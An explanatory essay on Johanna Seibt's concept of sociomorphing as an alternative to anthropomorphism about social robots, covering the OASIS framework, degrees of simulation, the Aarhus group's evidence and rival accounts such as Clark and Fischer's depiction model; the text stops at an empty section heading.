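# Sociomorphing: Johanna Seibt's alternative to anthropomorphism about robots

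## What is sociomorphing, and how does it differ from anthropomorphism?

Sociomorphing, a concept in the philosophy of robotics, means perceiving real social capacities in something that is not human, such as a robot or a dog, and interacting with it accordingly. Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt (2020) introduced the term in *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing* as an alternative to "anthropomorphizing", the attribution of human traits to non-human things. Johanna Seibt is a philosopher, Christina Vestergaard an anthropologist and Malene Damholdt a psychologist, all at Aarhus University in Denmark. Their paper is about social robots, which interact with people through social cues such as gaze, gesture and speech. Sociomorphing and anthropomorphizing are competing explanations of why people greet these robots, take turns with them and sometimes feel sorry for them.

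### The standard view

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) usually say that people anthropomorphize robots. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot head Kismet at MIT, made this part of the definition of social robots, which she called "the class of robots that people anthropomorphize in order to interact with them" (quoted by Seibt in Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, 2017). Breazeal wanted people to treat Kismet as if it were a socially aware creature with thoughts and feelings, and wrote that "believability is the goal" and "realism is not necessary".

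The chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes a disagreement about the tendency to anthropomorphize robots. Some ethicists regard it as a mistake that leaves people open to deception, while other ethicists and many roboticists think it is useful or even fitting. Designers who take the favourable view use the tendency as a tool by building robots that invite it. In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021) points out that designers, as well as users, anthropomorphize robots.

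*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reserves "anthropomorphism" for the human-likeness people perceive in a robot and uses "anthropomimesis" for the human-likeness designers build into it. A robot with a moulded human face has built-in human-likeness even when no one is looking at it. A disc-shaped vacuum cleaner has almost none, but its owner may still name it and scold it. Anyone who wants to reduce human-likeness therefore needs to know whether to change the robot or the way people see it.

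Seibt and her colleagues hold that, in at least some cases, the social partner a user responds to is really there. Ethicists who worry about deception and designers who try to create it agree that no such partner exists.

### The description problem

Part of the trouble is that roboticists borrow verbs from descriptions of people, writing that a robot "recognises" a face, "experiences" its surroundings or "smiles". In a lecture recorded in Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), Seibt remarked that a robot can "convey" five emotions only if it has them. She then made the same complaint about her hosts' project description, which referred to making robots aware of human beings.

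Researchers have no shared terms for what a robot is doing when its behavior looks social. Seibt and her co-authors call this the description problem. In 2017 Seibt had called it the "soft problem" of describing people's social interactions with robots without assuming from the outset that the robot has beliefs and intentions. The gap also affects policy. In 2010 the Danish Ethical Council judged interactions with care robots "too undignified for a human to enter into". Seibt objected that such a verdict rests on an impression of what a robot is, and that nobody had yet done the conceptual and empirical work to say what those interactions consist of.

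Seibt distinguishes four responses. Reductionists hold that the human word fits because what the robot does and what a person does are both just mechanism. Constructivists hold that people make their own concepts, so speakers may extend a word like "smile" to cover the machine. Fictionalists hold that the user is playing a game of make-believe in which the robot plays a person. Seibt's own response is diversification. She holds that robots literally have some social capacities and only simulate others, well or badly, and that researchers need a finer vocabulary to tell these cases apart. She rejects the fictionalist's "as if" because it hides the capacities that are real. She proposes OASIS, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions, as a framework for describing interactions between partners with unequal social capacities.

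Diversification conflicts with the traditional philosophical view that everyone who takes part in a social interaction must have demanding capacities. Hakli and Seibt list consciousness, rationality, intentionality (having thoughts and aims that are about something), free will and the ability to act on norms. Acting on norms requires more than orderly behaviour. Two drones that keep a set distance from each other behave in accordance with a rule, but they do not follow it, because following a rule involves some grasp of it as a rule.

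If social interaction requires both parties to meet a full list of requirements, including consciousness and intentions, the standard view of anthropomorphism is hard to avoid. A robot has neither, yet the person in front of it behaves socially, so the person must be imagining what the robot lacks. Bisconti and Possati, in *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, report that Seibt thinks this reasoning leads scholars to anthropomorphism. She accepts these facts about robots but disputes the assumption about social interaction. People deal socially with animals, which don't meet the full list either, so the list seems to describe only one kind of social interaction, that between human adults. A traditionalist can answer that a robot that keeps its distance from people is only coordinating with them, and that "social" should mean something more. The robot would still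 have that capacity, even if we no longer called it social.

### Five conditions

The 2020 paper defines sociomorphing by five conditions, S1 to S5, which *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) reproduces in full. A hospital transport robot might slow down in a corridor when a nurse crosses its path.

- S1: sociomorphing is direct perception. The nurse sees the robot make room for her, much as one sees at a glance that somebody is about to open a door. She does not work it out from evidence.
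- S2: what she perceives is a non-human capacity in a non-human thing. It may resemble a human capacity closely or hardly at all. The robot's slowing down is a little like a colleague's courtesy, and she does not mistake it for courtesy.
- S3: the perception arises in a practical interaction and also guides it. She keeps walking because the robot has slowed, and the successful crossing shapes what she expects of it tomorrow. A visitor who merely watches the two of them pass can sociomorph the robot as well.
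- S4: it typically happens before conscious thought, though it can be conscious.
- S5: the features she perceives are actual ones, "relative to an external observer". Someone outside the encounter, such as an engineer who knows the navigation software, can confirm that the robot does adjust its path to people.

Seibt and colleagues give the example of a person who can undress in front of a dog without being ashamed. The same person may talk to the dog all day, read its moods and expect it to respond to hers, so she is treating it as a social partner. But shame depends on how she expects an onlooker to interpret what he sees. If she were projecting a human mind onto the dog, she would expect it to see her nakedness as a human stranger would, and she would want to cover herself. Instead, she has adjusted her sense of how the other party will understand her to fit a dog, without any deliberation.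 Seibt and colleagues call this sense the second-person perspective.

This shows that people can engage socially with a partner while withholding at least one human capacity from it, but not that everything they do attribute to it is non-human. An owner who undresses in front of a dog without a thought may still believe that the dog feels guilty about the sofa, and people also undress in front of babies, who are human. Zebrowski and McGraw add a more social example. Robin Zebrowski's dog steals something, carries it into view and waits to be chased, and the angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog runs. Zebrowski and McGraw admit that it is risky to read human-style intentions into this. But Zebrowski isn't imagining the dog's part in the game, and she plays her own part by anticipating what this particular dog will do.

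Set side by side, the two concepts differ in three ways. "Anthropomorphizing" here has Seibt's narrow sense, the projection of fictional human social capacities.

| | Anthropomorphizing | Sociomorphing |
|---|---|---|
| What the person attributes | Human social capacities | Non-human social capacities |
| Whether the partner has them | No, they are fictional | Yes, they are actual |
| How the person arrives at them | By reflection and inference, to explain and predict behaviour | By direct perception, mostly before conscious thought |

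The contrast in the last row is the weakest. Bisconti and Possati take it from their reading of the 2020 paper, but many people see a face in the front of a car without reflecting, and other researchers define anthropomorphism in terms of perception. Researchers in the field also use the term loosely. *A Scoping Review of HRI Research on 'Anthropomorphism'* (Damholdt, Quick and colleagues, 2023) reports conceptual problems in this research that carry over into its methods. The contrast therefore rests mainly on the first two rows, which concern whether the capacity is human and whether it is real.

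The title of the 2020 paper also overstates its thesis. Seibt and colleagues claim that social interactions with robots are "not always" the result of anthropomorphizing, and in the abstract of the accompanying conference talk they say that these interactions are "often" the result of sociomorphing. Both can therefore happen, and the definition allows one person to do both to the same robot within a minute.

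### Where the idea came from

Seibt had the beginnings of the idea in her chapter of the 2017 volume, three years before the term "sociomorphing" appeared. She mentions people who treat the tallest tree as master of the garden, or a car as a companion because it starts in bad weather. In note 4 she asks whether "anthropomorphizing" is the right label. Treating something as a companion or a foe does not necessarily mean treating it as human, and the habit might better be called a way to "socialize" the world. In note 19 she explains that people respond to schematic cues, so upturned corners are enough for a smile, even on a mouse, a sponge or a tree. She suggests an evolutionary reason for this, which is that someone who mistakes a thing for a social agent can correct the error with little harm, whereas someone who fails to recognise a real one gives offence.

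These notes already separate the social from the human, but they do not yet require that the social capacity be real. Note 4 still refers to "projecting" social roles, and the evolutionary account in note 19 is about why people would tolerate false positives. The requirement of actual capacities first appears in the 2020 definition.

The Aarhus group spent several years in between on experiments under Integrative Social Robotics (ISR), a research programme it introduced in 2016. Vestergaard, Damholdt and Seibt (2022) describe its principles in *Reconfiguring RD&D processes*. Developers should think of their product as a new kind of social interaction rather than an object. Researchers from every relevant discipline, including the humanities, should take part from the start and describe each interaction from the perspectives of everyone in it as well as from outside. The people whom the robot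 will affect should have a say both before it arrives and after they have got used to it. The work should begin with values, under the group's Non-Replacement Maxim, which requires a robot's job to be something that people "should but cannot do". The paper deliberately leaves "cannot" open so that each project has to argue about it. In the Bielefeld lecture, Seibt gave the example of a robot with no apparent age or gender, which no human can match. Her group considered letting such a robot stand in for applicants in job interviews, where people from ethnic minorities in Denmark fare badly.

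During this collaboration, questionnaire results didn't match what the team observed. People who seemed little inclined to anthropomorphize still behaved as if they were in a social encounter with the robot. The team coined the word "sociomorphing" to name what those people were doing.

### A strict and a loose definition

Condition S5 makes "sociomorph" a success verb, like "notice". On the strict definition, people can sociomorph only a capacity that the robot has, just as they can notice a step only if it is there.

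Seibt and her colleagues do not always hold to this. Another passage of the 2020 paper, quoted by Bisconti and Possati, says that to sociomorph robots is to "attribute to them the capacities of social agents", though not of human ones. Two years later, Vestergaard and colleagues wrote that people sociomorph a robot when they deal with it as a social partner "without projecting human capacities to it". Neither description requires the robot to have any social capacities, since a person can attribute a capacity wrongly or engage with something on a false understanding of it.

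Suppose a woman in a care home talks to a robot every afternoon. She believes it senses her heartbeat from across the room and times its remarks to calm her. She knows no human could do this, and she doesn't think of the robot as a person. She sits still so it can take a reading, then waits for it to speak. In fact, the robot contains a loudspeaker and a timer, and the remarks come at random.

The woman in the care home is sociomorphing on the loose definition, because she engages with the robot socially and credits it with a capacity that isn't human, but not on the strict one, because the robot lacks that capacity. She isn't anthropomorphizing in Seibt's narrow sense either, since she projects nothing human onto the robot, so neither strict concept covers her. Seibt uses the word "sentimentalism" for overestimating a robot, but her examples are people who believe that a robot has emotions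 or that their cat loves them, and the woman makes a different sort of mistake.

If the engineer installs a working heartbeat sensor overnight, along with software that uses it, the woman has the same beliefs and does the same things the next afternoon, but by S5 her case may now qualify as strict sociomorphing. Strict sociomorphing is therefore a relation between a person and a machine, and no study of the person alone can establish it. Loose sociomorphing is a fact about the person, so an interview might be enough to establish it. But loose sociomorphing can be as mistaken as anthropomorphizing, so evidence of it doesn't show that people who respond socially to robots are free of illusion.

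S5 also doesn't specify who the external observer is. In the group's account of ISR, the observer may be a researcher or a passer-by, and a passer-by in the care home might well share the woman's belief. The group also holds that neither subjective interpretation nor objective observation is the truth about an interaction. That may be a sound approach to describing what an encounter means to the people in it, but it doesn't help determine whether there is a sensor in the casing. For S5 to work, the observer has to know how the robot operates.

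Seibt's later writing leans towards the loose reading. Seibt (2023), in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*, calls sociomorphing "currently a theoretical construct" and describes a process that begins with preconscious perception and moves on to more searching interpretation, as people try to anticipate what their partner can do, sometimes wrongly. Yet she insists in the same text that robots have certain basic capacities for social coordination, which is the strict reading's main requirement. The two readings could be reconciled if "sociomorphing" meant the attempt to gauge a non-human partner and S5 applied only when the attempt succeeds. Interviews and behaviour would then be evidence of the attempt, but only examining the robot could settle whether the attempt had succeeded.

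## How can a robot have real social capacities without a human mind?

An engineer who wants to check whether a robot has the social capacity someone perceives in it needs a more specific question than whether the robot is social. Greeting a person, for example, involves stopping at a suitable distance, waiting for a turn to speak, knowing who the person is and meaning what one says, and a machine might manage only the first two. OASIS therefore divides social interaction into coordination capacities, which are abilities to adjust one's behaviour to somebody else's.

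### Ten levels of coordination

Vestergaard and colleagues rank the capacities on ten levels. Level 1 consists of socio-biological mechanisms, the automatic adjustments that animals have evolved. People in a lift do roughly this when somebody steps in and everyone shuffles to stay as far apart as possible. At level 10, people plan together consciously, recognise one another as partners and share an intention.

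Seibt described the intermediate levels in the lecture recorded by Bielefeld University. Just above the biological mechanisms are habits that individuals pick up from their society, such as how near to stand and when to take a turn in conversation. The next level is etiquette, which people mostly follow without being able to state the rules. A higher level is the ability to see at a glance what someone is doing, and the one above that is the ability to work it out by inference or by imagining oneself in the other's place. The top three levels concern joint work. Two people may coordinate while each pursues their own goal, fit their plans together because neither can succeed alone, or act as a team and feel that the team itself is doing the work.

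Seibt doesn't think it matters whether the scale has nine levels or eleven. She built it by collecting definitions of social interaction from different disciplines, assuming that each definition described something real. In her chapter in Hakli and Seibt's volume, she had already proposed replacing the sharp line between social and non-social interactions with degrees of sociality.

Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken, two other contributors to that volume, also rank social behaviour, but they set a threshold for full social agency. In their first stage, agents conform to patterns that dominant members of a group enforce. In the second, they follow a rule because others expect it, and in the third, because they understand that the rule itself applies to every case of its kind. Brandl and Esken set the threshold at the third stage, which they think robots are unlikely to reach. But they assign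 only the second stage to three-year-olds who protest when somebody breaks a rule. Three-year-olds plainly interact socially, so reaching the third stage can't be a condition for social interaction, even if it is one for full social agency.

### Realising a capacity and simulating it

A robot realises a capacity when it has that capacity in full, and simulates it when it produces a process that only resembles the real one. According to Vestergaard and colleagues, a robot that greets someone may realise the preconscious part of the coordination but can only simulate speaking with intent. The "actual" capacities in the definition of sociomorphing are therefore primarily the low-level ones.

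Seibt refers to evolution at the bottom level to exclude merely mechanical correlations, so it may be unclear how a robot, which did not evolve, could realise a mechanism that evolution produced. Her wider philosophy suggests an answer. In an interview, *Conversation with Johanna Seibt* (Racciatti, 2017), she explained that she takes the world to consist of processes, which she identifies by what they do rather than where they are. When it rains, no thing does the raining, and the same activity can go on in several places. Keeping one's distance, understood as such an activity, could go on in both a nurse and a hospital transport robot.

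Mark Bickhard, who also thinks the world consists of processes, reaches the opposite conclusion about today's robots. As Hakli and Seibt summarise his argument, a living thing has to keep maintaining itself, which gives it a stake in what happens. Agents establish and repair social relations because they have this stake. Present-day robots have no stake in anything, so Bickhard holds that they only simulate social behaviour, though he allows that a robot with the right sort of self-maintaining organisation could be social.

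Seibt and Bickhard disagree about whether the transport robot's keeping clear of people is a social activity when nothing is at stake for the robot, even if they agree about how it moves. Seibt's view is easier to defend for spacing and turn-taking than for making up after an insult. In spacing and turn-taking, an observer can find the whole pattern of adjustment in the machine, but it isn't clear what would be left of making up if neither party had minded the insult.

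Above the low levels, robots mostly simulate, and Seibt also argues against treating this as make-believe. Breazeal wrote of people interacting with a robot "as if it were a person". Seibt objects that "person" doesn't describe features the way "tall" does. Calling something a person means taking on commitments towards it, and a commitment is either made or not, so someone who pretends to promise has not promised. In her 2023 commentary, Seibt adds that a rescue robot can issue commands on someone's behalf "but not as Hamlet". The argument shows that pretend commitments bind nobody, but not that people who chat with robots never pretend, and some surely do.

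Simulation, by contrast, is a similarity between the process by which a person does something and the process by which the robot does it. Seibt distinguishes five degrees, from functional replication, the closest, where the similarity is fine-grained and extends to all the working parts of the process, to approximation, the loosest, where the similarity is only coarse. The examples below, in which a visitor returns to a reception desk, are invented to illustrate the order of the degrees and don't reproduce Seibt's formal definitions.

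| Degree of simulation | How a reception robot might "recognise" the visitor |
|---|---|
| Functionally replicating | It picks out her face, matches it to a stored record of her last visit and uses the record to choose what to do next |
| Imitating | It matches her face to a name but stores nothing about her visits |
| Mimicking | It detects her key card and turns to her with the look and timing of someone who knows her |
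| Displaying | It raises its eyebrows at every face |
| Approximating | It turns towards anything that moves |

### A greeting in three parts

Level measures how demanding a capacity is, while degree separately measures how closely a robot's version resembles the human one. A single action can have parts at different levels, so Vestergaard and colleagues grade each part separately. Their schematic example has parts at levels 4, 1 and 7.

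In the Bielefeld University lecture, Seibt graded each part of a greeting in which one person recognises another, smiles and says hello. She gave Kismet a low grade for recognition, which it only displays, and a lower one for its smile, which only approximates a human one. She graded its voice higher, classing its "hello" as mimicking. Sophia, a much later humanoid robot with a flexible face, did better on the smile and worse on the voice. Seibt made up these grades for the sake of argument. Still, although both robots greet people, grades like these would show how their greetings differ and which part an engineer could improve.

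Each part of the greeting can occur in six modes, realisation and the five degrees of simulation, so one partner can perform the three parts in 6³ = 216 ways. The other partner also has 216 ways, which makes 216 × 216 = 46,656 combinations for the pair. Both partners realise all three parts in only one of these, the case that traditional theories of social interaction describe. In another 215, the human realises all three parts and the robot falls short in at least one. In general, each partner can perform an action with *n* parts in 6ⁿ ways, so adding a handshake to the greeting would raise the number of combinations to about 1.7 million. The grades are rough despite these exact counts, and two observers could easily disagree about whether a smile is displayed or mimicked.

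The combinations also show why Seibt calls interactions more or less asymmetric. She told Racciatti that the question is now how unequally an interaction distributes capacities such as consciousness and emotion, rather than whether a robot has them. An interaction is radically asymmetric if only the human has these capacities and projects them onto the robot without basis. The asymmetry decreases as the robot's simulation of them improves enough to justify attributing them to it by the criteria people ordinarily apply to one another. Seibt thinks these criteria are "less demanding than philosophers think".

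The degree of simulation also affects what people perceive. Seibt suggests that Kismet's smile takes so much interpretation that people see it as a mere depiction of a smile, while Sophia's smile, or that of the humanoid robot Ameca, may strike them as an insincere smile. The effect can also differ between two actions of the same robot. People experience the ceremonial bow of Honda's Asimo as a depiction of bowing, but when it points to the right, they simply take it to be pointing.

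In 2022 Vestergaard and colleagues observed that robots of the time could generally simulate higher-level actions only to a lower degree than lower-level ones. A robot might steer through a crowd very well but converse poorly. This pattern is an empirical generalisation and doesn't follow from the definitions. A robot could speak fluently but keep interrupting people, and so perform better at the higher level. By the time of the Bielefeld lecture, Seibt thought the pattern no longer quite held, and software that converses well clearly doesn't fit it easily. OASIS can accommodate such machines because its two measures are independent. But when machines simulate the highest-level actions well, it becomes more important to say where a close simulation ends and the real capacity begins.

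### Seven perspectives on a handshake

Levels and degrees describe what a robot does. OASIS also has to describe what the participants think they are doing together, so Vestergaard and colleagues distinguish at least seven perspectives on an interaction between two people. Suppose that Anna holds out her hand to Ben.

- From the first-person perspective, Anna is holding out her hand.
- From the second-person perspective, she expects Ben to see her movement as the offer of a handshake.
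- From an internal third-person perspective, she imagines how an onlooker would understand the scene, as two people greeting each other.

Ben has the same three perspectives, which makes six. The seventh belongs to an actual observer, who may see something else. During the pandemic, for example, a passer-by might have seen two people breaking COVID rules. Anna and Ben can also misunderstand each other consistently and finish the encounter without trouble, so that only the observer notices.

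If Ben is a robot, he has no views to enter in his three places, so Vestergaard and colleagues use the roboticist's views, as translated into the robot's functions, shape and movements. Zebrowski and McGraw suspect that designers also matter because users tend to fall back on what they think the system was designed to do. Users can misjudge the designer's plan. For example, a hotel guest might take a robot's pause for politeness when the software is just slow. If a gesture results from machine learning, there may be no roboticist who intended it, and it is then unclear whose view belongs in the robot's places.

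Most of OASIS's account of human experience depends on the second-person perspective. Two peers assume by default that both have the capacities their interaction requires. With a robot, Anna gives up this assumption and wonders, mostly without noticing, whether the machine is clever enough to recognize her outstretched hand as a greeting. She may also form an idea of what she is to the robot. In the Bielefeld University lecture, Seibt compared a cat owner who thinks she is only a source of food and comfort to her cat with one who thinks her cat loves her. Their cats may behave identically, but the two owners experience being with a cat differently.

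Seibt and colleagues call such an experience a type of experienced sociality. It is what being with a friend, a stranger, a dog or a robot feels like, and they hypothesise that each form of sociomorphing goes with its own type. Vestergaard and colleagues write that researchers can "read off" the type from a person's report of how she expects the robot to understand her. Yet they also present the link between expectations and experiences as a hypothesis they still have to test. The link holds by definition if the expectation defines the type, but if the type is a feeling, somebody has to show that the feeling varies with the expectation.

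MIT researcher Sherry Turkle's visit to Cog, a humanoid robot there, suggests that people can experience a robot as social without expecting it to understand much of their behaviour. Turkle knew what Cog could and couldn't do, and she was sceptical about the project. But when its head turned to follow her she was pleased, to her embarrassment, and she began competing with another visitor for its attention. Zebrowski and McGraw quote her account as an example of experienced sociality. Asked beforehand how much Cog would understand of her behaviour, Turkle would presumably have said "very little". Seibt can reply that the relevant expectation is preconscious, and that at this level Turkle did expect Cog to notice her. But then a person's own report is a poor guide to the expectation, and researchers would need to infer it from her behaviour, which is much less direct.

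### Is the scale still human-centred?

Sociomorphing concerns non-human capacities, but the degrees of simulation measure how closely a robot's process resembles a human one. Bisconti and Possati argue that OASIS therefore keeps part of the outlook it was supposed to replace, since a scale from poor to perfect resemblance is a scale of anthropomorphism. They accept such a scale for encounters between one person and one robot. Designers model today's robots on human interaction, experimenters usually give them human tasks, and the standard measures refer to human attributes. Bisconti and Possati think other forms of sociality have little chance to appear in such a setting.

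Bisconti and Possati propose actor-network theory for groups, a sociological approach they take from Bruno Latour and Michel Callon. Researchers who use it treat both people and things as actors, and ask how much each changes the relations among the others. In a nursing home, residents and a robot respond to each other, but residents also interact with one another through the robot when they cuddle it together or discuss what it has just done. Their example is Paro, a robotic seal that does rather little but still gets elderly people to interact with one another. They would measure how much a robot increases contact within a group and how far it can lead the group's negotiations over who does what. Even a malfunction might make a robot more social by these measures, because it gives people something to sort out. They would abandon OASIS for such networks, and they regard anthropomorphizing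 and sociomorphing as inseparable aspects of how a network changes.

A defender of OASIS can accept that it is human-centred. Aarhus University's *Research output* lists a 2026 chapter by Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt whose title calls OASIS "A Human-Centered Descriptive Framework". People base much of what they expect from a robot on their dealings with other people, so human action is a reasonable standard for describing their experience of it.

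This reply doesn't help with capacities that have no human counterpart. The care-home robot with the working heartbeat sensor can detect a pulse from across the room. No human can do this, so there is no human process for the robot to resemble, and none of the five degrees applies. The levels handle this case better. Adjusting one's behaviour to another's bodily state is a fairly basic form of coordination, however that state is sensed, and a defender can argue that the robot realises it. Zebrowski and McGraw have already shown that the concept of sociomorphing can be separated from the degrees. They keep the concept but drop the commitments to simulation and imitation, because they are interested in machines that might one day think.

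The defender has a stronger case against replacing OASIS with actor-network theory. If the measure is contact within a group, a lift stuck between floors could score higher than a robot that waits its turn, because it too makes neighbours talk to each other. Bisconti and Possati would answer that people recognise the robot, unlike the lift, as a "quasi-other". But explaining what people recognise in the robot requires describing what it can do, and actor-network theory lacks the terms to do that.

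OASIS still has trouble describing groups. It could be extended by giving each participant a second-person perspective on every other one. Three residents and a robot would then have five perspectives each, or 21 in total with the outside observer's. But a researcher who recorded all 21 would still have no way to describe the effect that interests Bisconti and Possati. They suggest that residents with a robot may start talking to each other in a different tone of voice, as people do when they cuddle a pet together. Grading the robot's smile or its "hello" would not capture this change, because it happens between the residents.

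## Do people really sociomorph robots, or does something else explain their behaviour?

A mismatch involving two questionnaires led the Aarhus group to coin "sociomorphing". The Attitudes towards Social Robots scale (ASOR) measures which mental, practical and moral capacities people ascribe to robots, and the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (AMPH) measures how readily someone anthropomorphizes animals, artefacts and natural events in general. Damholdt, Vestergaard and Seibt (2020) argued in *Testing for ‘anthropomorphization’* for combining such measures with other methods.

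Vestergaard and colleagues point out that a researcher who saw only the participants' low scores would have concluded that they did not anthropomorphize, while one who only watched them go "through the motions or scripts of a social interaction" would have concluded that they did. The group also used interviews, and concluded that participants were working out a new way of being with a social partner.

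The published evidence is thin. Vestergaard and colleagues describe the mismatch in a few sentences and don't say how many people took part, what they scored or how many of the low scorers behaved socially. They also don't report the results of the two questionnaires separately. This matters because AMPH measures a general disposition to anthropomorphise, and someone who doesn't treat her car as a person may still anthropomorphise a robot that turns its head and speaks to her.

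The interviews are more informative. One participant was unsure at first whether they were interacting with the robot at all, then noticed that it reacted to speech: "I just had to adjust to talking to it." Another wondered whether this was the way to greet a robot, and asked, "Will it think about it if I don't greet it". A third didn't know what to say, or "how much it expected me to say to it". Vestergaard and colleagues take these remarks to show that people were looking at their own actions from the robot's point of view. That seems right, since people don't usually wonder what an appliance expects of them.

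The person who asks whether the robot will think about a missed greeting hasn't assumed that it will, even though the words "think" and "expected" sound like anthropomorphizing. She doesn't know what she is dealing with. Her uncertainty fits poorly with the standard view, and also with the definition of sociomorphing as direct perception of a capacity. The interviews fit much better with the later, searching phase that Seibt added to her account in 2023.

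Questionnaires and interviews also prompt people to use the researchers' words. Damholdt, Vestergaard and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking people to describe a robot in three words of their own. When they sorted the words into cognitive and emotional ones, they found no consistent statistical effect, so the method has not yet produced evidence for either side.

### What a low score rules out

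Whether a low score rules out anthropomorphizing depends on how the term is defined, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. The 2023 review by Damholdt and colleagues covered 57 studies from 2000 to 2020 and, according to *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, found seven definitions in them.

*Calm beats cute* (Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima et al., 2026), a study of robots that guide breathing exercises, treats anthropomorphism as the conscious attribution of human characteristics. If that is right, someone who sincerely denies that a robot has human capacities probably isn't anthropomorphizing it, and the Aarhus group's inference holds. But if people can anthropomorphize without being aware of it, a questionnaire could miss it, because it records only what they will endorse on reflection. A man might truthfully tick "no" beside every mental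 capacity and a minute later take the robot's silence for sulking. He would show the same combination of low score and social behaviour that the Aarhus group found, but without sociomorphing.

A second rival explanation involves no attribution. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in the 1990s that people respond to computers and other media by the social rules they use with one another, an idea now known as "computers are social actors". Buchem and colleagues describe the mechanism as automatic and unconscious. A face or a voice sets off a social response, whether or not the user thinks the machine resembles a person. According to *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, Reeves and Nass thought people fall back on human rules because they have no others ready for dealing with technical devices. They didn't think users were confused about what a computer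 is.

One of Nass's experiments is hard to explain as sociomorphing. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe how a computer taught participants a set of facts, using a male voice for half of them and a female voice for the rest. Participants later said the male-voiced computer knew more about technology than romance, and the female-voiced one the reverse. The computer had no such difference in knowledge for them to perceive, and the stereotype they applied to it is about men and women. This does not contradict Seibt and her colleagues, who claim only that social responses to robots are not always anthropomorphizing. But it shows that a few cues are enough to produce social responses even when the machine lacks the matching capacity.

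The automatic account has difficulty explaining the Aarhus interviews, because people responding automatically wouldn't stop to wonder how to greet a robot. Clark and Fischer object that people differ in whether they respond. In one study 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% with a talking robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. If responding were automatic, they argue, it wouldn't depend on people's willingness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the three figures come from different robots in different places, and a person can feel an automatic urge to return a "hello" but suppress it.

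### A test

The Aarhus group planned to look for correlations between the capacities people anticipate in a robot and the type of sociality they experience with it. Such correlations would support the group's typology, but they wouldn't rule out rival explanations. Someone who anthropomorphizes a robot will anticipate human capacities in it and feel in human company, so anthropomorphism would also produce a correlation.

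A better test would use a robot whose looks don't match its abilities. The mismatch is essential because, as Zebrowski and McGraw report, the 2020 paper allows that people may sometimes be unable to perceive any difference between a robot's capacity and the human one. In those cases, the perceiver's experience could be the same under either theory.

A card game could test whether people sociomorph robots. Suppose a woman plays against a robot that has large painted eyes on its head but its only camera at knee height, and that plays well whenever she lets her cards droop. Hiding one's cards is a social act that depends on a view of what the other player can see, so the experimenter would observe whether, after an hour, she shields her cards from the eyes or the camera. If she is treating the robot as a human opponent, or if the painted eyes trigger a habit, she should still shield them from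 the eyes. If she is sociomorphing, she should shield them from the camera, even when the experimenter distracts her by making her count backwards, because sociomorphing is supposed to work mostly without conscious thought. Moving the camera should then change her behaviour even though the robot looks the same. The game couldn't distinguish habit from unaware anthropomorphizing, but it could provide evidence against both.

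The closest existing research to this is about speech. Speakers adapt what they say to the listener, using short words for a toddler and jargon for a colleague, which linguists call recipient design. Fischer and Seibt (2022) combined this idea with the Aarhus concepts in *Recipient Design, Sociomorphing and Experienced Sociality*. This is a promising line of research because how people talk to a robot reveals what they expect it to understand, without researchers having to ask them.

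Kerstin Fischer, who studies language and technology at the University of Southern Denmark, had already found that the more types of grammatically complex instructions a robot produces, the more of them people expect it to understand. This inference works for humans, because a person who can say a complicated sentence can nearly always understand one, but a robot may be playing back a recording. Fischer's participants seem to have been sociomorphing and anthropomorphizing at once, since they adjusted to what the particular robot did but assumed that its abilities were linked in the way a person's are.

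### Robots as characters

Fischer also proposed the most developed alternative to sociomorphing, together with Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford. They start from the fact that people talk to robots even though they know robots are machines. They argue that people take a social robot to be a depiction of a social agent, as a puppet, a doll or a ventriloquist's dummy is.

Someone pointing at Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say that it is marble from Carrara, that it is a statue, and that it is David getting ready to kill Goliath. Clark and Fischer find the same three layers in the humanoid robot Asimo. The first is a machine of metal, plastic and sensors. The second is a prop, which includes some of the machine's features, such as its shape and movements, but not others, such as the hinges in its fingers. The third is the character that the prop depicts, a small humanlike fellow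 who enjoys kicking a ball. People keep track of all three layers and move between them quickly.

The audience at *Hamlet* imagines being in Denmark, unseen and unable to intervene. With a robot, people imagine that a fictional character is in the room and that they are interacting with him, and the ball they see him kick is a real one.

Clark and Fischer illustrate this with Smooth, an armless robot that carries drinks. It offered water to three Danes, speaking English. One of them, whom they call Beth, took a glass. When Smooth said "Cheers!" she lifted it and said "Cheers" back. Then she tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish while still smiling at the robot, which would have been rude if Smooth had been a person. Her friend Arne had meanwhile walked round the back to see what Smooth was carrying. Clark and Fischer say that Beth played along with the character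 for a moment and then stopped, while Arne never played along. They call people like Beth players and people like Arne non-players.

The idea that people are playing along explains the Aarhus mismatch at least as well as sociomorphing does. Someone who is playing along doesn't believe that the robot has human capacities, so she scores low on a questionnaire about them. She still acts out a social interaction because that is part of playing along.

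Clark and Fischer also use their three layers to explain some puzzling interview data. Ninety children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered forty questions. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie, so at least 49% must have said both. Clark and Fischer think the name was ambiguous, and that "Robovie" meant the character in the answers about feelings and the machine in the answers about selling.

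Seibt's supporters could read the same interviews differently. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% of the children wouldn't say either way, and one said, "he's half living, half not". That child could have been describing a puppet, but could equally have met a new sort of partner and had no word for it. The 60% who credited Robovie with feelings may have been wrong about it, in which case they were anthropomorphizing in the ordinary sense. To tell these readings apart, the interviewers would have had to ask whether the children meant the machine or the character it portrayed.

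The depiction model is difficult to refute because it allows people to switch layers. In the card game, a player might shield her hand from the painted eyes or from the camera. Clark and Fischer could accept either result, since the first would count as engaging with the character and the second as attending to the machine.

### Seibt's objections and the reply

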